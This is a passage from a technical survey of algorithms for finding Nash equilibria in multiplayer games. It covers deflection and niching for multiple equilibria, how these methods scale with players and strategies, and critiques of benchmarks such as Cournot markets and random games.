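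Methods other than evolutionary search can have this problem too. Turocy ran Gambit's simplicial subdivision, which follows a path through a grid of mixed profiles, from five random starting points on a version of the three-player game with nine equilibria. All five runs ended at the equilibrium with payoffs of 9, 8 and 12. If the nine equilibria had been equally likely, the chance of all five runs ending at the same one would have been 1 in 6,561.

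### What deflection does at a known equilibrium

Deflection is meant to stop a search from returning to an equilibrium it has already found, but it doesn't fully do so when the score v is zero there. Near an equilibrium, v shrinks with the square of the distance, while the tanh term it is divided by shrinks only in proportion to the distance, so the quotient still tends to zero.

Suppose each player in the three-player game moves a small probability δ from their strategy in the equilibrium at (1, 1, 1) to their other strategy. From this new profile, the players could gain about 9δ, 8δ and 12δ by changing strategy, so v is about 289δ². The profile is √6 × δ away from the equilibrium, so its score after deflection is about 118δ, which shrinks to zero along with δ.

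The search stores only an approximation of the equilibrium. Suppose the first run stops at v = 10⁻⁸, where δ is about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Deflection makes the score infinite at the stored point, but the exact equilibrium lies 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ away, where v is 0 and tanh is not, so the deflected score there is exactly 0. A second run can therefore return to the same equilibrium, passing the threshold of 10⁻⁸ once δ falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. It must get about 260 times closer than the first run did, which double precision allows and which takes perhaps 50% more generations than the first run.

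In the 2005 results for the first game, CMA-ES had eight runs to find three equilibria, so at least five runs found nothing new. In the repetition with the fewest evaluations, the eight runs together used at most 19,932. A failed run would have used 10,000, so at most one failed, and at least four must have stopped at an equilibrium the search had already found.

These repeats waste effort but do not produce false equilibria. Tanh never exceeds 1, so deflection can only raise a score, and any profile with F below the threshold also has v below it.

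Parsopoulos and Vrahatis warned in 2004 that deflection should not be used on its own when the lowest score is zero, and proposed two remedies. The 2005 paper, which they wrote with a third author, describes neither remedy.

One remedy is to add a constant c to v before dividing. The score then becomes infinite at a known equilibrium, but the minima near other equilibria shift, because moving away from the known equilibrium can now lower the score. With c = 1 and (1, 1, 1) already found, the minimum near the equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2, 1) moves to a profile where v is about 0.002, so a search that waits for v to reach 10⁻⁸ would never stop there. The displacement shrinks in proportion to c, and with c = 0.001 the value of v at the minimum is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The threshold must also apply to v and not to F, since F can no longer fall below c.

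The other remedy is *repulsion*, which pushes away any particle that comes within a set radius of a known solution. Parsopoulos and Vrahatis tested it with deflection on a function that has 12 global minima, on average about 3 apart in each direction. With a suitable radius, the swarm found all 12 in every run. With a radius of 0.1, it found all 12 in 21 of 30 runs, because particles got stuck in the ring of artificial local minima that deflection creates around each known solution. With a radius of 4, it found all 12 in only 3 of 30 runs, because the repulsion zones covered solutions the swarm had not yet found.

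For a game, the right radius depends on how close together the equilibria are, which is not fully known before the search. The two closest equilibria of the three-player game are 0.42 apart, so a radius of 0.5 around either would hide the other. The program measures distance between rescaled profiles. If it used the raw numbers, doubling them all would change the distance without changing the strategies, so the search could escape deflection without finding new strategies.

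### Crowding and niching

Restarts and deflection look for equilibria one at a time. *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) explains that niching methods keep several equilibria in a single population by letting candidates compete only with similar ones, much as species compete within a niche but not between niches.

Crowding, which Gaskó and colleagues used for strong equilibria, is one such method. René Thomsen added it to differential evolution by comparing each child with the whole population to find the member closest to it, according to *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* (2015). In the three-player game, a child near (0, 0, 1) would replace a member near the same point if the child scored lower, but it would not replace members near (1, 1, 1), even if they scored worse.

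The population must have at least one member per equilibrium. The ten members that Pavlidis and colleagues used for the three-player game would be enough for its nine equilibria, but not for 13. Fine adjustment also becomes slower. If the population is spread evenly over nine equilibria, the two members whose difference sets a step are near the same equilibrium only about one time in nine, and the other steps are long jumps.

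*Fitness sharing*, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson introduced, instead makes a candidate's fitness worse the more neighbours it has. Multiplying v by the number of neighbours runs into the same difficulty as deflection, because zero times any number is still zero. The program first has to convert v into a quantity to maximise, such as 1/(1 + v), and then divide that by the number of neighbours.

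Lung and Dumitrescu (2007), in *An Evolutionary Model for Solving Multiplayer Noncooperative Games*, used *roaming optimization*, which evolves 10 to 30 small populations in isolation. When a population produces no child better than its best parent, the method copies that parent into an archive, which it continues to refine. Over 30 repetitions on four of the games from 2005, it found every equilibrium every time in the three games with four or five players, and an average of 8.83 of the 9 equilibria in the three-player game.

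This beats every deflection average in three of the four games, most clearly in the five-player game, where the best deflection average was 3.4 out of 5. In the game with three equilibria, it ties with four deflection algorithms that also found all three in every repetition. The comparison is incomplete, though, because Lung and Dumitrescu took the other algorithms' results from the 2005 paper, did not count evaluations, and do not say how small v had to be for an equilibrium to count as found. A looser threshold than 10⁻⁸ would make the task easier. The settings suggest that the method also needed fewer evaluations. If every member has one child per generation, the five-player game took about 15,000, while the swarm that averaged 3.4 used several hundred thousand.

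### Games with infinitely many equilibria

Counting equilibria makes sense only if they are separate points. *Towards a Black-Box Solver for Finite Games* (Turocy, 2007) gives an example, due to Robert Nau and co-authors, of a game with three players and two strategies each whose equilibria are not separate points.

| Combination | Payoffs to players 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| T, L, X | 0, 0, 2 |
| T, R, X | 0, 3, 0 |
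| B, L, X | 3, 0, 0 |
| T, L, Y | 1, 1, 0 |
| B, R, Y | 0, 0, 3 |
| any other | 0, 0, 0 |

The combination B, R, Y is an isolated equilibrium. The others form one connected line in three pieces:

- Players 1 and 2 play T and R, and player 3 plays X with any probability from 1/4 to 1.
- Players 1 and 2 play B and L, and player 3 plays X with any probability from 1/4 to 1.
- Player 3 plays X with probability exactly 1/4, and players 1 and 2 mix along a curve that joins the other two pieces.

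Restarts on this game would keep finding new points on the line for as long as the search ran. Deflection would not stop this, because it raises the score around a known point but leaves every other point on the line at zero. Repulsion would stop it, but the number of equilibria reported would then depend on the radius. The line is about 4.1 long, so the search could report up to about 40 equilibria with a radius of 0.1 and about 400 with a radius of 0.01.

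It is more useful to find a set of points that describes the whole line. *Heuristics and optimization based methods for the detection of generalized nash games* (2026) looks for such sets in games where a player's available strategies depend on what the others choose. It compares evolving populations with numerical solvers run from many starting points, and proposes measures of how well the resulting points describe the solution set.

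### Knowing when the list is complete

No stopping rule for these searches can prove that they have found every equilibrium, and deciding whether a game has even a second equilibrium is hard in the worst case. Statistics can only bound the probability that another run would find a new one. If 18 successful runs all end at the same equilibrium, the probability that another successful run would end elsewhere is below about 15 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The game could still have twelve other equilibria that a run reaches with a probability of 1 percent each.

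Robert Wilson proved in 1971 that almost every finite game has an odd number of equilibria, and all six benchmark games do. If a search finds an even number, that is a sign that at least one is missing, but an odd count can also be incomplete.

Some methods lack even a numerical test for success. Rykunov, in *Evolving Strategies*, reruns a coevolutionary algorithm with different random seeds to find several equilibria, and suggests inspecting the results by hand to judge convergence. Rykunov studies the algorithm's settings on the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, so the study cannot show how many equilibria the reruns would miss in a game with several.

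Polynomial solvers can in principle list every isolated equilibrium because they check every possible *support* (the sets of pure strategies that the players use). For each support, they solve the indifference equations and discard solutions with negative probabilities or profitable deviations. The three-player game has 27 combinations of supports, but in Turocy's 2016 demonstration Gambit examined only 11 because it ruled out the rest in advance.

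Listing the equilibria is fast for games as small as the benchmarks. Turocy's 2007 program combined Gambit with PHCpack, a solver for polynomial systems. On a single 2.8 GHz Pentium, it solved games with random payoffs in an average of about half a second for four players with two strategies each, 4.6 seconds for five players with two each, and 1.8 seconds for three players with three each. Pavlidis and colleagues could measure which equilibria their algorithms missed only because a solver of this kind had already listed them.

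In practice, the solvers can also miss equilibria. Lung and Dumitrescu report that Gambit's 2007 version found seven of the nine in the three-player game. The 2016 version also found seven, then stalled on the support where all three players mix, which contains the other two. On the game with the line of equilibria, it returned only the three pure ones.

The solver's advantage over an evolutionary search is that it can report which supports it could not resolve. The current version of Gambit divides the space of mixed profiles on each support into smaller and smaller rectangles, and by default stops work on a support after 20,000 rectangles. It can report every support where it reached this limit and every *singular* support, where the equations may have a continuum of solutions. According to Gambit's manual, a singular support does not always contain equilibria, so the user has to examine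 it separately.

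## What happens as players are added

With n players and m strategies each, a candidate solution is a mixed profile of n × m probabilities, while the payoff table holds n × mⁿ payoffs. Adding a player therefore makes each candidate a little longer but multiplies the size of the table.

| Players | Strategies each | Numbers per candidate | Payoffs in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 24 |
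| 5 | 2 | 10 | 160 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 10,240 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 279,936 |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 32 billion |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 billion |

The six benchmark games that Pavlidis and colleagues used in 2005 had at most 160 payoffs each, so their experiments barely tested the effect of large payoff tables.

To score a mixed profile, an algorithm goes through the whole payoff table once, weighting each payoff by the probability that the other players choose the strategies that lead to it. At a billion payoffs per second, this takes 100 seconds for ten players with ten strategies each, so 100 generations of 50 candidates take almost six days. Checking whether a pure profile is an equilibrium in the same game requires only 100 payoffs, ten for the profile itself and 90 for the players' alternative strategies, nine each.

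### Games that don't need the full table

Sometimes a formula gives the payoffs, as in a Cournot market, where a firm's profit depends only on its own output and the total output of all firms. With mixed strategies, a formula alone is not enough, because it gives the payoff at one pure profile and the algorithm still has to average over all the combinations. The large Cournot experiments avoid this averaging because every firm plays a single quantity.

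In a network game, each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and those of a few neighbours. If ten players have three neighbours and ten strategies each, 100,000 payoffs describe the whole game instead of 100 billion. The number of payoffs grows in proportion to the number of players, reaching 10 million for 1,000 players. Polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of separate two-player games against each opponent, need only 9,000 payoffs for ten players with ten strategies each.

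Symmetric games need fewer payoffs because only the number of opponents choosing each strategy matters, not which opponents they are. Ten players with ten strategies need 486,200 payoffs, and 1,000 players with two strategies need 2,000. If the search looks only for equilibria in which everybody plays the same mixture, each candidate has m numbers, one per strategy, however many players there are. This search misses any equilibrium in which identical players behave differently, such as the four pure equilibria in a game where players must split into unequal groups.

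Sampling works for any game that a program can simulate. The algorithm draws pure profiles from the mixture, computes what each player would get from each strategy against the opponents drawn, and averages the results. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 draws give each average a standard error of at most 0.005, regardless of the number of players. For ten players with ten strategies each, this requires computing a million payoffs instead of 100 billion. Reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many draws. The noise also biases any score that takes a maximum over estimated gains.

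Evolution strategies can also estimate the direction in which a player should change by perturbing the player's parameters at random and weighting each perturbation by the resulting payoff. The usual version perturbs one player at a time, so 100 players need 100 simulations per step. Martin and Sandholm (2024), in *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient*, perturb all players at once and use the same simulation for all of them, so the number of simulations no longer depends on the number of players. They report much shorter run times on several games, including auctions. However, the other players' perturbations add noise to each player's estimate. If every opponent affected a player's payoff as strongly as the player's own choice does, the variance would grow roughly in proportion to the number of players and cancel the benefit of running fewer simulations. In a large auction, a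 single opponent usually has little effect, so most of the benefit should remain.

A candidate solution can stay the same size as players are added. In *Solving Infinite-Player Games with Player-to-Strategy Networks*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) train one neural network that takes a player as input and returns that player's strategy. The search adjusts a fixed number of network weights, even for infinitely many players. This presumably works best when similar players should behave similarly.

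How a study reports its error matters more when there are many players. If 999 players have no regret and one has a regret of 1, the average regret is 0.001, but the profile is only a 1-equilibrium. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025), which approximates a large game by one with a continuous population, distinguishes a small average regret from an ε-equilibrium.

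### Cournot markets with up to 1,000 firms

Researchers have mostly tested evolutionary algorithms with large numbers of players on Cournot markets. Sărăşan and colleagues used a market in which the price is 205 minus total output and each unit costs 3, so each of n firms produces 202/(n + 1) in equilibrium. They compared GSLA, their genetic algorithm with local search, to NSGA-II adapted to use Nash ascendancy. They ran each algorithm 30 times for each number of firms, with a population of 75, 250 generations, and starting outputs between 0 and 100.

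The table gives the average distance between the best profile found and the equilibrium. The percentages are this distance divided by the length of the equilibrium profile, treated as a vector of outputs.

| Firms | Equilibrium output per firm | GSLA: distance | GSLA: relative error | NSGA-II: distance | NSGA-II: relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.3 | 0.00007 | below 0.001% | 0.0008 | below 0.001% |
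| 5 | 33.7 | 0.0005 | below 0.001% | 1.32 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 18.4 | 0.003 | 0.005% | 7.47 | 13% |
| 20 | 9.6 | 0.27 | 0.6% | 18.98 | 44% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 0.38 | 1.4% | 26.38 | 94% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 2.2% | 89.04 | 445% |

The percentages assume Euclidean distance, but Sărăşan and colleagues do not specify which distance they used. If the distance were the largest error of any single firm, GSLA's error at 100 firms would be 22 percent instead of 2.2 percent.

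If no firm produced anything, the relative error would be 100 percent. NSGA-II's error was about that large with 50 firms and more than four times that with 100. Its distance of 89 from the equilibrium in the 100-firm game is the same as if every firm produced about 11 units instead of 2. Total output would then be about 1,090 units, in a market where the price reaches zero at 205.

Mihoc, Lung and Dumitrescu (2010), in *Notes on a fitness solution for Nash equilibria in large games*, observed that evolutionary algorithms do poorly with hundreds of players and asked whether the algorithms or the comparison rule were to blame. The rule probably contributes here. Random starting profiles for 100 firms have a total output of about 5,000, so every firm would gain by producing less. Nash ascendancy then ranks one profile above another if more firms produce less in it. A new profile in which 51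 firms produce one unit less and 49 produce thirty units more beats the old one, although total output rises by 1,419. The budget also stayed at 18,750 profiles while each profile became 50 times longer.

GSLA uses the same rule, so most of its advantage probably comes from the local search. This search lets one firm at a time improve its own profit, which avoids the majority vote. However, the study does not count the extra payoff calculations that the local search needs.

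Even at GSLA's distance of 2.2 percent from equilibrium, the firms' profits depend heavily on the direction of their errors. If half of the 100 firms produce 0.045 too much and the other half 0.045 too little, total output is correct and each firm's regret is 0.0005. If all of them produce 0.045 too much, the distance is the same, but the price falls below cost and each firm loses about 5, compared with an equilibrium profit of 4. In general, all profit disappears if every firm exceeds its equilibrium output by a fraction 1/n, so total output has to be more precise as firms are added. A study of this market should report regret as well as distance.

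Lung, Mihoc and Dumitrescu applied *Nash extremal optimisation* to large Cournot games in 2011. Extremal optimisation, which Stefan Boettcher and Allon Percus introduced, repeatedly replaces the worst part of one solution with a random value and stores the best solution so far, so it has no population in the usual sense. In the Nash version, the worst part is the strategy of the player with the lowest payoff, and Nash ascendancy is the test of whether the result is better than the best so far. This suits a Cournot market rather well, because the firm that produces least has the lowest profit when the price is above cost, and the firm that produces most has the lowest profit when the price is below cost.

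Lung and Sturzu-Năstase (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Chemistry Model for Nash Equilibria Detection*, tested games with up to 1,000 firms. Their method treats strategy profiles as molecules that react to form new profiles, and a generative relation steers the reactions towards equilibrium. Lung (2018), in *Adaptive artificial chemistry for Nash equilibria approximation*, tested an adaptive version on Cournot markets with up to 1,000 firms.

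### Why this market is easy

Finding an equilibrium among 1,000 firms sounds impressive, but the linear Cournot market has the hidden common objective that makes updating one firm at a time converge. Game theorists call such a function, which rises whenever any player raises their own payoff, a *potential function*. With a for the price at zero output, c for the unit cost, qᵢ for firm i's output and Q for total output, it can be written as

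F = (a − c)Q − ½Q² − ½ Σᵢ qᵢ².

The first term is linear and the other two are negative squares, so F is concave. It curves downwards in every direction and has a single peak, at the equilibrium. Solving the game therefore means maximising one smooth function, however many firms there are.

Standard optimisers handle this kind of function easily. F curves n + 1 times as sharply when all firms change output together as when output moves from one firm to another. These are its only two curvatures, so the conjugate gradient method reaches the peak in two steps for any number of firms, apart from rounding error. Some methods need neither a population nor derivatives. *Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Infinitely-Many Players*, by Frihauf, Krstic and Başar, proves that one such method converges for quadratic games with infinitely many players. Each player measures only their own payoff, varies their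 action slightly in a regular wave, and moves in the direction that increases that payoff.

GSLA's local search is itself a hill climb on F, since every step that raises one firm's profit raises F by the same amount. It stops when no firm gains by changing its output by a fixed amount e, so every firm is within e/2 of its best reply. Each firm's regret is then at most e²/4 for any number of firms n, but the distance from equilibrium can be as large as e√n. This may be why GSLA's distance keeps growing slowly between 20 and 100 firms. Sărăşan and colleagues do not report e.

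Other popular test games have the same weakness. Martin and Sandholm cite a result that symmetric auctions, where all bidders are alike and use the same bidding rule, are potential games. They also cite a proof that if each player keeps adjusting their strategy in the direction that raises their own payoff, play converges to equilibrium whenever the potential is pseudoconcave (roughly, flat only at its maximum), even with noisy payoffs. A large symmetric auction may therefore take a lot of computation to simulate without being hard to solve.

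### What a hard test would need

A hard test game should have no potential function, and it should have mixed equilibria, players who differ from each other, and payoffs that depend on more than a total across players. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave a test for potential functions in 1996. It uses closed loops of strategy changes in which one player switches at a time. If the players' gains from their own switches don't add up to zero around some loop, the game has no potential function that matches those gains exactly. The game's equilibria should also be known, or the study should report the largest regret.

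Matching pennies has an n-player version that meets several of these conditions. The players are arranged in a ring, and each chooses heads or tails. Each player wants to match the next, except the last, who wants to differ from the first. A player gets 1 for success and −1 for failure. If player 1 chose heads more than half the time, the last player would choose tails, the one before would match that, and so on back to player 1, who would also choose tails, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out player 1 favouring tails, so in the only equilibrium everyone chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

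This game needs only four payoffs per player, or 4,000 for 1,000 players. But if everyone starts on heads and players switch one at a time to improve their payoffs, a switch to tails travels backwards around the ring, followed by a switch back to heads, and the cycle never ends. Each switch raises that player's payoff by 2, so the gains over a full cycle of 2n switches total 4n, and the game therefore has no potential function. Methods that rely on one-at-a-time improvement, such as GSLA's local search, fail here.

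Games with random payoffs can get easier to solve as players are added. Wang and colleagues tested their gradient method on games with two to six players and ten strategies per player, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Averaged over 100 games of each size, the error stayed small and sometimes fell as the games grew. The researchers cite an earlier conjecture that random games do not represent all kinds of games.

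Adding players makes the even mixture a better approximate equilibrium, mostly because payoffs average out. When everyone mixes all ten strategies evenly in a two-player game, the payoff from each strategy is an average of ten random numbers, and the best strategy beats the average one by about 0.14. With six players, each payoff is an average of 100,000 random numbers, and the advantage shrinks to about 0.0014, so the even mixture is already a good approximate equilibrium before any search begins.

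### Tests on other games

The most convincing older test with many players comes from electricity markets. *Nash equilibrium as the minimum of a function* (Beck, Cherkaoui and colleagues, 2007) used a genetic algorithm with 40 candidates to minimise the sum of regrets over pure profiles. Each producer chose one of 21 to 31 prices, and a market-clearing rule determined the profits. The genetic algorithm's results are averages over ten runs.

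| Producers | Equilibria | Time to find all by exhaustive search | Time to find one by genetic algorithm | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 86 s | 12 s | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.4 hours | 20 s | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.4 days | 14 s | 15 |
| 5 | unknown | not attempted | 24 s | 18 |
| 10 | unknown | not attempted | 33 s | 18 |
| 20 | unknown | not attempted | 134 s | 17 |
| 30 | unknown | not attempted | 37 minutes | 54 |

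These are exact pure equilibria, because the algorithm stopped only when the score reached zero. Exhaustive search slows down by a factor of almost 60 with each producer, so five producers would have taken about 200 days. The genetic algorithm's time rises much more slowly up to 20 producers and then jumps seventeenfold at 30. (The introduction says "a few minutes" for 30 producers, which does not fit the 37 minutes in the results.)

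Demand also rises relative to capacity as producers are added. At the highest allowed price, buyers want about 4 percent of the producers' capacity in a typical two-producer market and about 75 percent in a typical 30-producer market. The results therefore combine the effects of more players and stronger demand. These markets are still a better test than the linear Cournot market, and the results show that a population can find a pure equilibrium among more than 20³⁰ profiles when the payoffs take little computation.

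Most tests from 2025 and 2026 on games without a convenient potential function use small games. Wang and colleagues also drew games with three to five players and three to five strategies from GAMUT, a standard collection of test games. Their gradient method did best on nine classes of these games, but no algorithm did best on every class. One of the nine is the congestion game, which always has a potential function.

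Chen presents the combination of gradient descent and particle swarm as a method for any number of players, but tests it only on three-player rock-paper-scissors. Each player's payoff is the sum of two ordinary rock-paper-scissors games, one against each opponent. Linear programming can solve such sums of two-player zero-sum games, so the test avoids the main difficulty of adding a third player. Ganzfried likewise notes that the algorithm for evolutionarily stable strategies extends to more than three players, but the experiments mostly use three.

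*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (June 2026) shows that exact methods can fail on small games with only three players. The test game is a simplified poker in which each player gets one card and there is a single round of betting. The best exact solver took 1.1 seconds with four cards in the deck but had not finished after eight hours with five. The paper's own gradient descent method reached a largest regret of 0.0016 on the five-card game after 20,000 steps.

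That figure comes from minimising the sum of the players' regrets. Minimising the largest regret directly gave 0.0236, about 15 times worse. Evolutionary algorithms don't use slopes, but they probably face a similar problem when the largest regret is the fitness. A mutation that reduces one player's regret then improves the fitness only if that player currently has the largest regret, which becomes less likely as players are added.

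*A consensus-based algorithm for non-convex multiplayer games* (Chenchene, Huang and Qiu, 2023) gives each player a separate swarm of particles. Each swarm drifts towards a weighted average of its best members, scored against the average positions of the other swarms. The paper tests the method on a four-player Cournot market with several goods and a nonlinear price. As the number of goods rose from 2 to 20, the swarms needed exponentially more particles to reach high accuracy. Adding a player does not increase the dimension of any particle, but the tests did not vary the number of players in that market.

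The recent test with the most players applies a genetic algorithm to course bidding. Yang's *A Genetic Algorithm for Nash Equilibrium Analysis of Competitive Course Bidding Mechanisms* simulates 500 students who each divide 100 credits among four of 50 courses. Every course has 20 seats and admits the highest bidders. If a group of tied bidders exceeds the remaining seats, the course rejects all of them and everyone who bid less.

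Yang evolves three parameters for each student rather than the bids themselves. The parameters weight how much the student values a course, how popular the course is, and a constant, and a formula turns them into bids. In each generation, the half of the students whose admissions are most valuable survive. The algorithm creates the rest by averaging the survivors' parameters and adding random changes.

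The weight on a student's own preferences rose almost linearly throughout, and students concentrated more of their credits on one or two courses. Average fitness stayed near 0.5. Yang attributes this plateau to the limited number of seats, and the arithmetic supports this. The 500 students apply for 2,000 places but there are only 1,000 seats, so on average a student gets at most two of four courses, worth about half the total value if admission is unrelated to preference. The plateau therefore does not show whether the bids are near an equilibrium. The rising weight suggests that they are not, because strategies were still changing when the simulation ended.

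Selection is also unreliable in this setup, since a student who wants unpopular courses does well with almost any parameters. Yang does not report regret, though it would be easy to compute here. With everyone else's bids fixed, one can find the lowest winning bid for each of a student's four courses, then check the 16 combinations of courses for the most valuable one that fits within 100 credits. For all 500 students, that is 8,000 combinations.

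## What happens as strategies are added

With two players, the payoff table grows only with the square of the number of strategies. Two players with 100 strategies each have 20,000 payoffs, fewer than the 38,880 of five players with six strategies each. The number of possible supports (the sets of strategies a player might mix) grows much faster. A player with 100 strategies has about 10³⁰ of them, too many for any solver to go through. An evolutionary search doesn't require the support to be known in advance, so it seems well suited to such games.

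### Direct Evolutionary Search with up to 100 strategies

Lung tested Direct Evolutionary Search, which selects profiles by Nash ascendancy and changes them by mutation alone, on three classes of game from the GAMUT generator:

- *Bertrand oligopoly*, in which firms set prices and customers buy from the cheapest.
- *Bidirectional local-effect games*, in which a player's payoff depends on how many others choose the same strategy or one linked to it. Lung used three patterns of links.
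- *Covariance games*, in which payoffs are random but the players' payoffs at each pure profile are correlated, here at 0.9.

This makes five kinds of game, counting each pattern of links separately. Lung tested the search on each kind with two players and 10, 20, 50 or 100 strategies, and with five players and 2, 4 or 6 strategies. With a population of 100, the search found an equilibrium in every run in all 35 settings. Lung does not report how many evaluations this took, or how close to an equilibrium a profile had to be to count as one.

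The effort is known for seven smaller games, where the population was 50. The table shows five of them.

| Game | Players | Strategies each | Average generations | Average evaluations | Standard deviation of evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 2 | 2 | 498 | 0.23 million | 0.06 million |
| Simplified poker | 2 | 4 and 2 | 794 | 0.42 million | 0.13 million |
| G2 | 3 | 3 | 931 | 1.1 million | 0.4 million |
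| O'Neill's game | 2 | 4 | 8,218 | 6.6 million | 21.6 million |
| G1 | 3 | 2 | 11,941 | 15.5 million | 17.3 million |

G1 has only two strategies per player, and every player mixes both at its equilibrium. It took 14 times as many evaluations as G2, which has more strategies. For comparison, Turocy's 2007 polynomial solver listed every equilibrium of larger random games, with four players, in about half a second.

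The mutation step probably explains some of these differences better than the size of the game does. If every mutation changes a value by exactly 0.5, soon only the values 0, 0.5 and 1 remain. In matching pennies, two of a player's nine possible settings give an even mixture, so both players have one in about 1 in 20 combinations of their settings. In O'Neill's game, each player's equilibrium probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Only one of a player's 81 settings (1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5) gives these, so both players have it in 1 in 6,561 combinations. The search took about 17 times as many generations in O'Neill's game as in matching pennies.

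The average distance from the equilibrium in O'Neill's game was 0.00003, not zero, so the description of the mutation may be incomplete. The standard deviation is more than three times the average, which suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the total.

### Scanning the pure profiles

The perfect record on the GAMUT games looks less impressive beside a much simpler method. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer, 2026) tests a short program that looks for the pure profile with the smallest ε. The program found the best pure profile of every game within two seconds, on five GAMUT classes with up to six players and six strategies each and 30 random games per setting.

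Only one of the five classes, random graphical games, consistently produced games whose equilibria they considered non-trivial. The other four include bidirectional local-effect games and covariance games, which together make up 28 of Lung's 35 settings.

Lung's games were also small enough for this scan. Černý and colleagues scanned games with up to 6⁶ = 46,656 pure profiles, while Lung's largest games have 10,000 (two players with 100 strategies each) and 7,776 (five players with six each).

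Bertrand oligopoly, which the 2026 test did not include, also typically has a pure equilibrium, in which firms charge their cost or just above it. Lung's 35 successes therefore probably show only that the search can find a pure equilibrium in games that have one.

Covariance games usually have many pure equilibria. A game with two players, 100 strategies each, and normally distributed payoffs with a correlation of 0.9 has about 37 on average. Guessing pure profiles at random would find one after about 270 tries. Correlation raises the number of equilibria because a cell that is good for one player is usually good for the other, so neither wants to switch strategies.

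### Why random games mislead

Pure equilibria are common even when the players' payoffs are unrelated. Suppose n players have m strategies each, and every payoff is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, so ties never occur. A pure profile is an equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the others' choices. Each player's strategy is a best response with probability 1/m, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability m⁻ⁿ. There are mⁿ pure profiles, so a random game has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size.

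As players or strategies are added to a random game, the distribution of the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, according to the review of earlier work in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025). About 37 percent of large random games have no pure equilibrium, 37 percent have one and 26 percent have several. The chance of at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent. With two players, it falls towards that limit, from 87.5 percent with two strategies each to 67 percent with ten and 63.6 percent with 100.

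Ties make pure equilibria more common. For games with two strategies per player, *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) gives the average number of pure equilibria as (1 + α)ⁿ, where n is the number of players and α is the probability that two payoffs tie. When payoffs are random whole numbers from 0 to 9, α is 0.1, and a game with 20 players has 6.7 pure equilibria on average. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (2025) proves that if the set of possible payoffs grows more slowly than the number of players, the chance of a pure equilibrium tends to 1. Rounding the payoffs in a test therefore makes it easier, because rounding creates ties.

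Approximate equilibria are more common still. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1 and ε is small, a player's regret at a random pure profile is at most ε with probability about 1/m + ε, so the expected number of pure ε-equilibria is about (1 + mε)ⁿ. For two players and ε = 0.05, that is 2.25 with ten strategies each and 36 with 100. If a study accepts any profile with a regret of 0.05 or less, going from ten strategies to 100 makes success on random games more likely, even though the payoff table becomes a hundred times larger. The expected number also grows without limit as players are added, in line with the 2025 paper's result that for any ε above zero, pure ε-equilibria exist in a broad class of games with many players.

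The even mixture also becomes a better approximate equilibrium with more strategies, just as it does with more players. In a two-player uniform random game, its regret falls from about 0.14 with ten strategies each to about 0.07 with 100. An evolutionary algorithm that starts from spread-out mixtures therefore begins with lower regret in the larger game.

Random games without a pure equilibrium usually have a simple mixed one. Černý and colleagues cite a 2007 proof by Bárány, Vempala and Vetta that, as strategies are added to a two-player game with normal or uniform random payoffs, the probability of an equilibrium in which each player mixes only two strategies tends to 1.

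A solver can exploit this. In *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham try small supports first and favour those in which the players mix similar numbers of strategies. On many classes of games, this approach performed well against established solvers, including Lemke–Howson for two players. Two players with 100 strategies each have 10,000 pairs of single strategies and 24.5 million pairs of two-strategy supports. Checking them all is a lot of work, but they are a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁶⁰ pairs of supports in total.

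Černý and colleagues put the fully random games in an appendix because they considered the results uninformative. Their main tests used random graphical games, in which each player's random payoffs depend only on neighbours in a network. They seem to have screened these as well, since their plots show 96 games with gaps in the seed numbers. If they generated seeds 1 to 10 or 1 to 30 for each setting, as the numbering suggests, they kept 96 of 280 games, or 34 percent. That is close to the 37 percent of random games that have no pure equilibrium.

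A test of how well a method handles many strategies should use games whose equilibria require many strategies. One that is easy to build is matching pennies with m options instead of two. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. For every m, the only equilibrium is for both players to mix all m options evenly, so a method can't find it by searching only pure profiles or small supports. Suppose there are 100 options and both players mix evenly over the same 20. Player 2 then earns 0.95 but could earn 1 by switching to any of the other 80, so the regret is 0.05. If they use only five options, the regret is 0.2. Among the small games that Lung describes as having a fully mixed equilibrium, the largest has four strategies per player.

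### Strategies too many to list

In some games a strategy is a combination of smaller choices. In a *competitive knapsack game*, each player picks items that fit within a weight limit, and the value of an item depends on who else picks it. With 50 items there are about 10¹⁵ subsets, so a player's regret can't be computed by trying every alternative. Finding the best reply is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

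*Regret-Based Nash Equilibrium Sorting Genetic Algorithm for Combinatorial Game Theory Problems* (Konak and Kulturel-Konak, 2022) presents *RNESGA*, a genetic algorithm for such games. Like coevolution, it gives each player a separate population, but it selects strategies by regret instead of payoff. Since it cannot list all the alternatives, it presumably measures regret against the other candidates in the same player's population.

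A small example shows how this works and where it can go wrong. Two players choose from the same four items, and each player's choices can weigh at most 7 in total. If both choose the same item, they split its value.

| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 2 |

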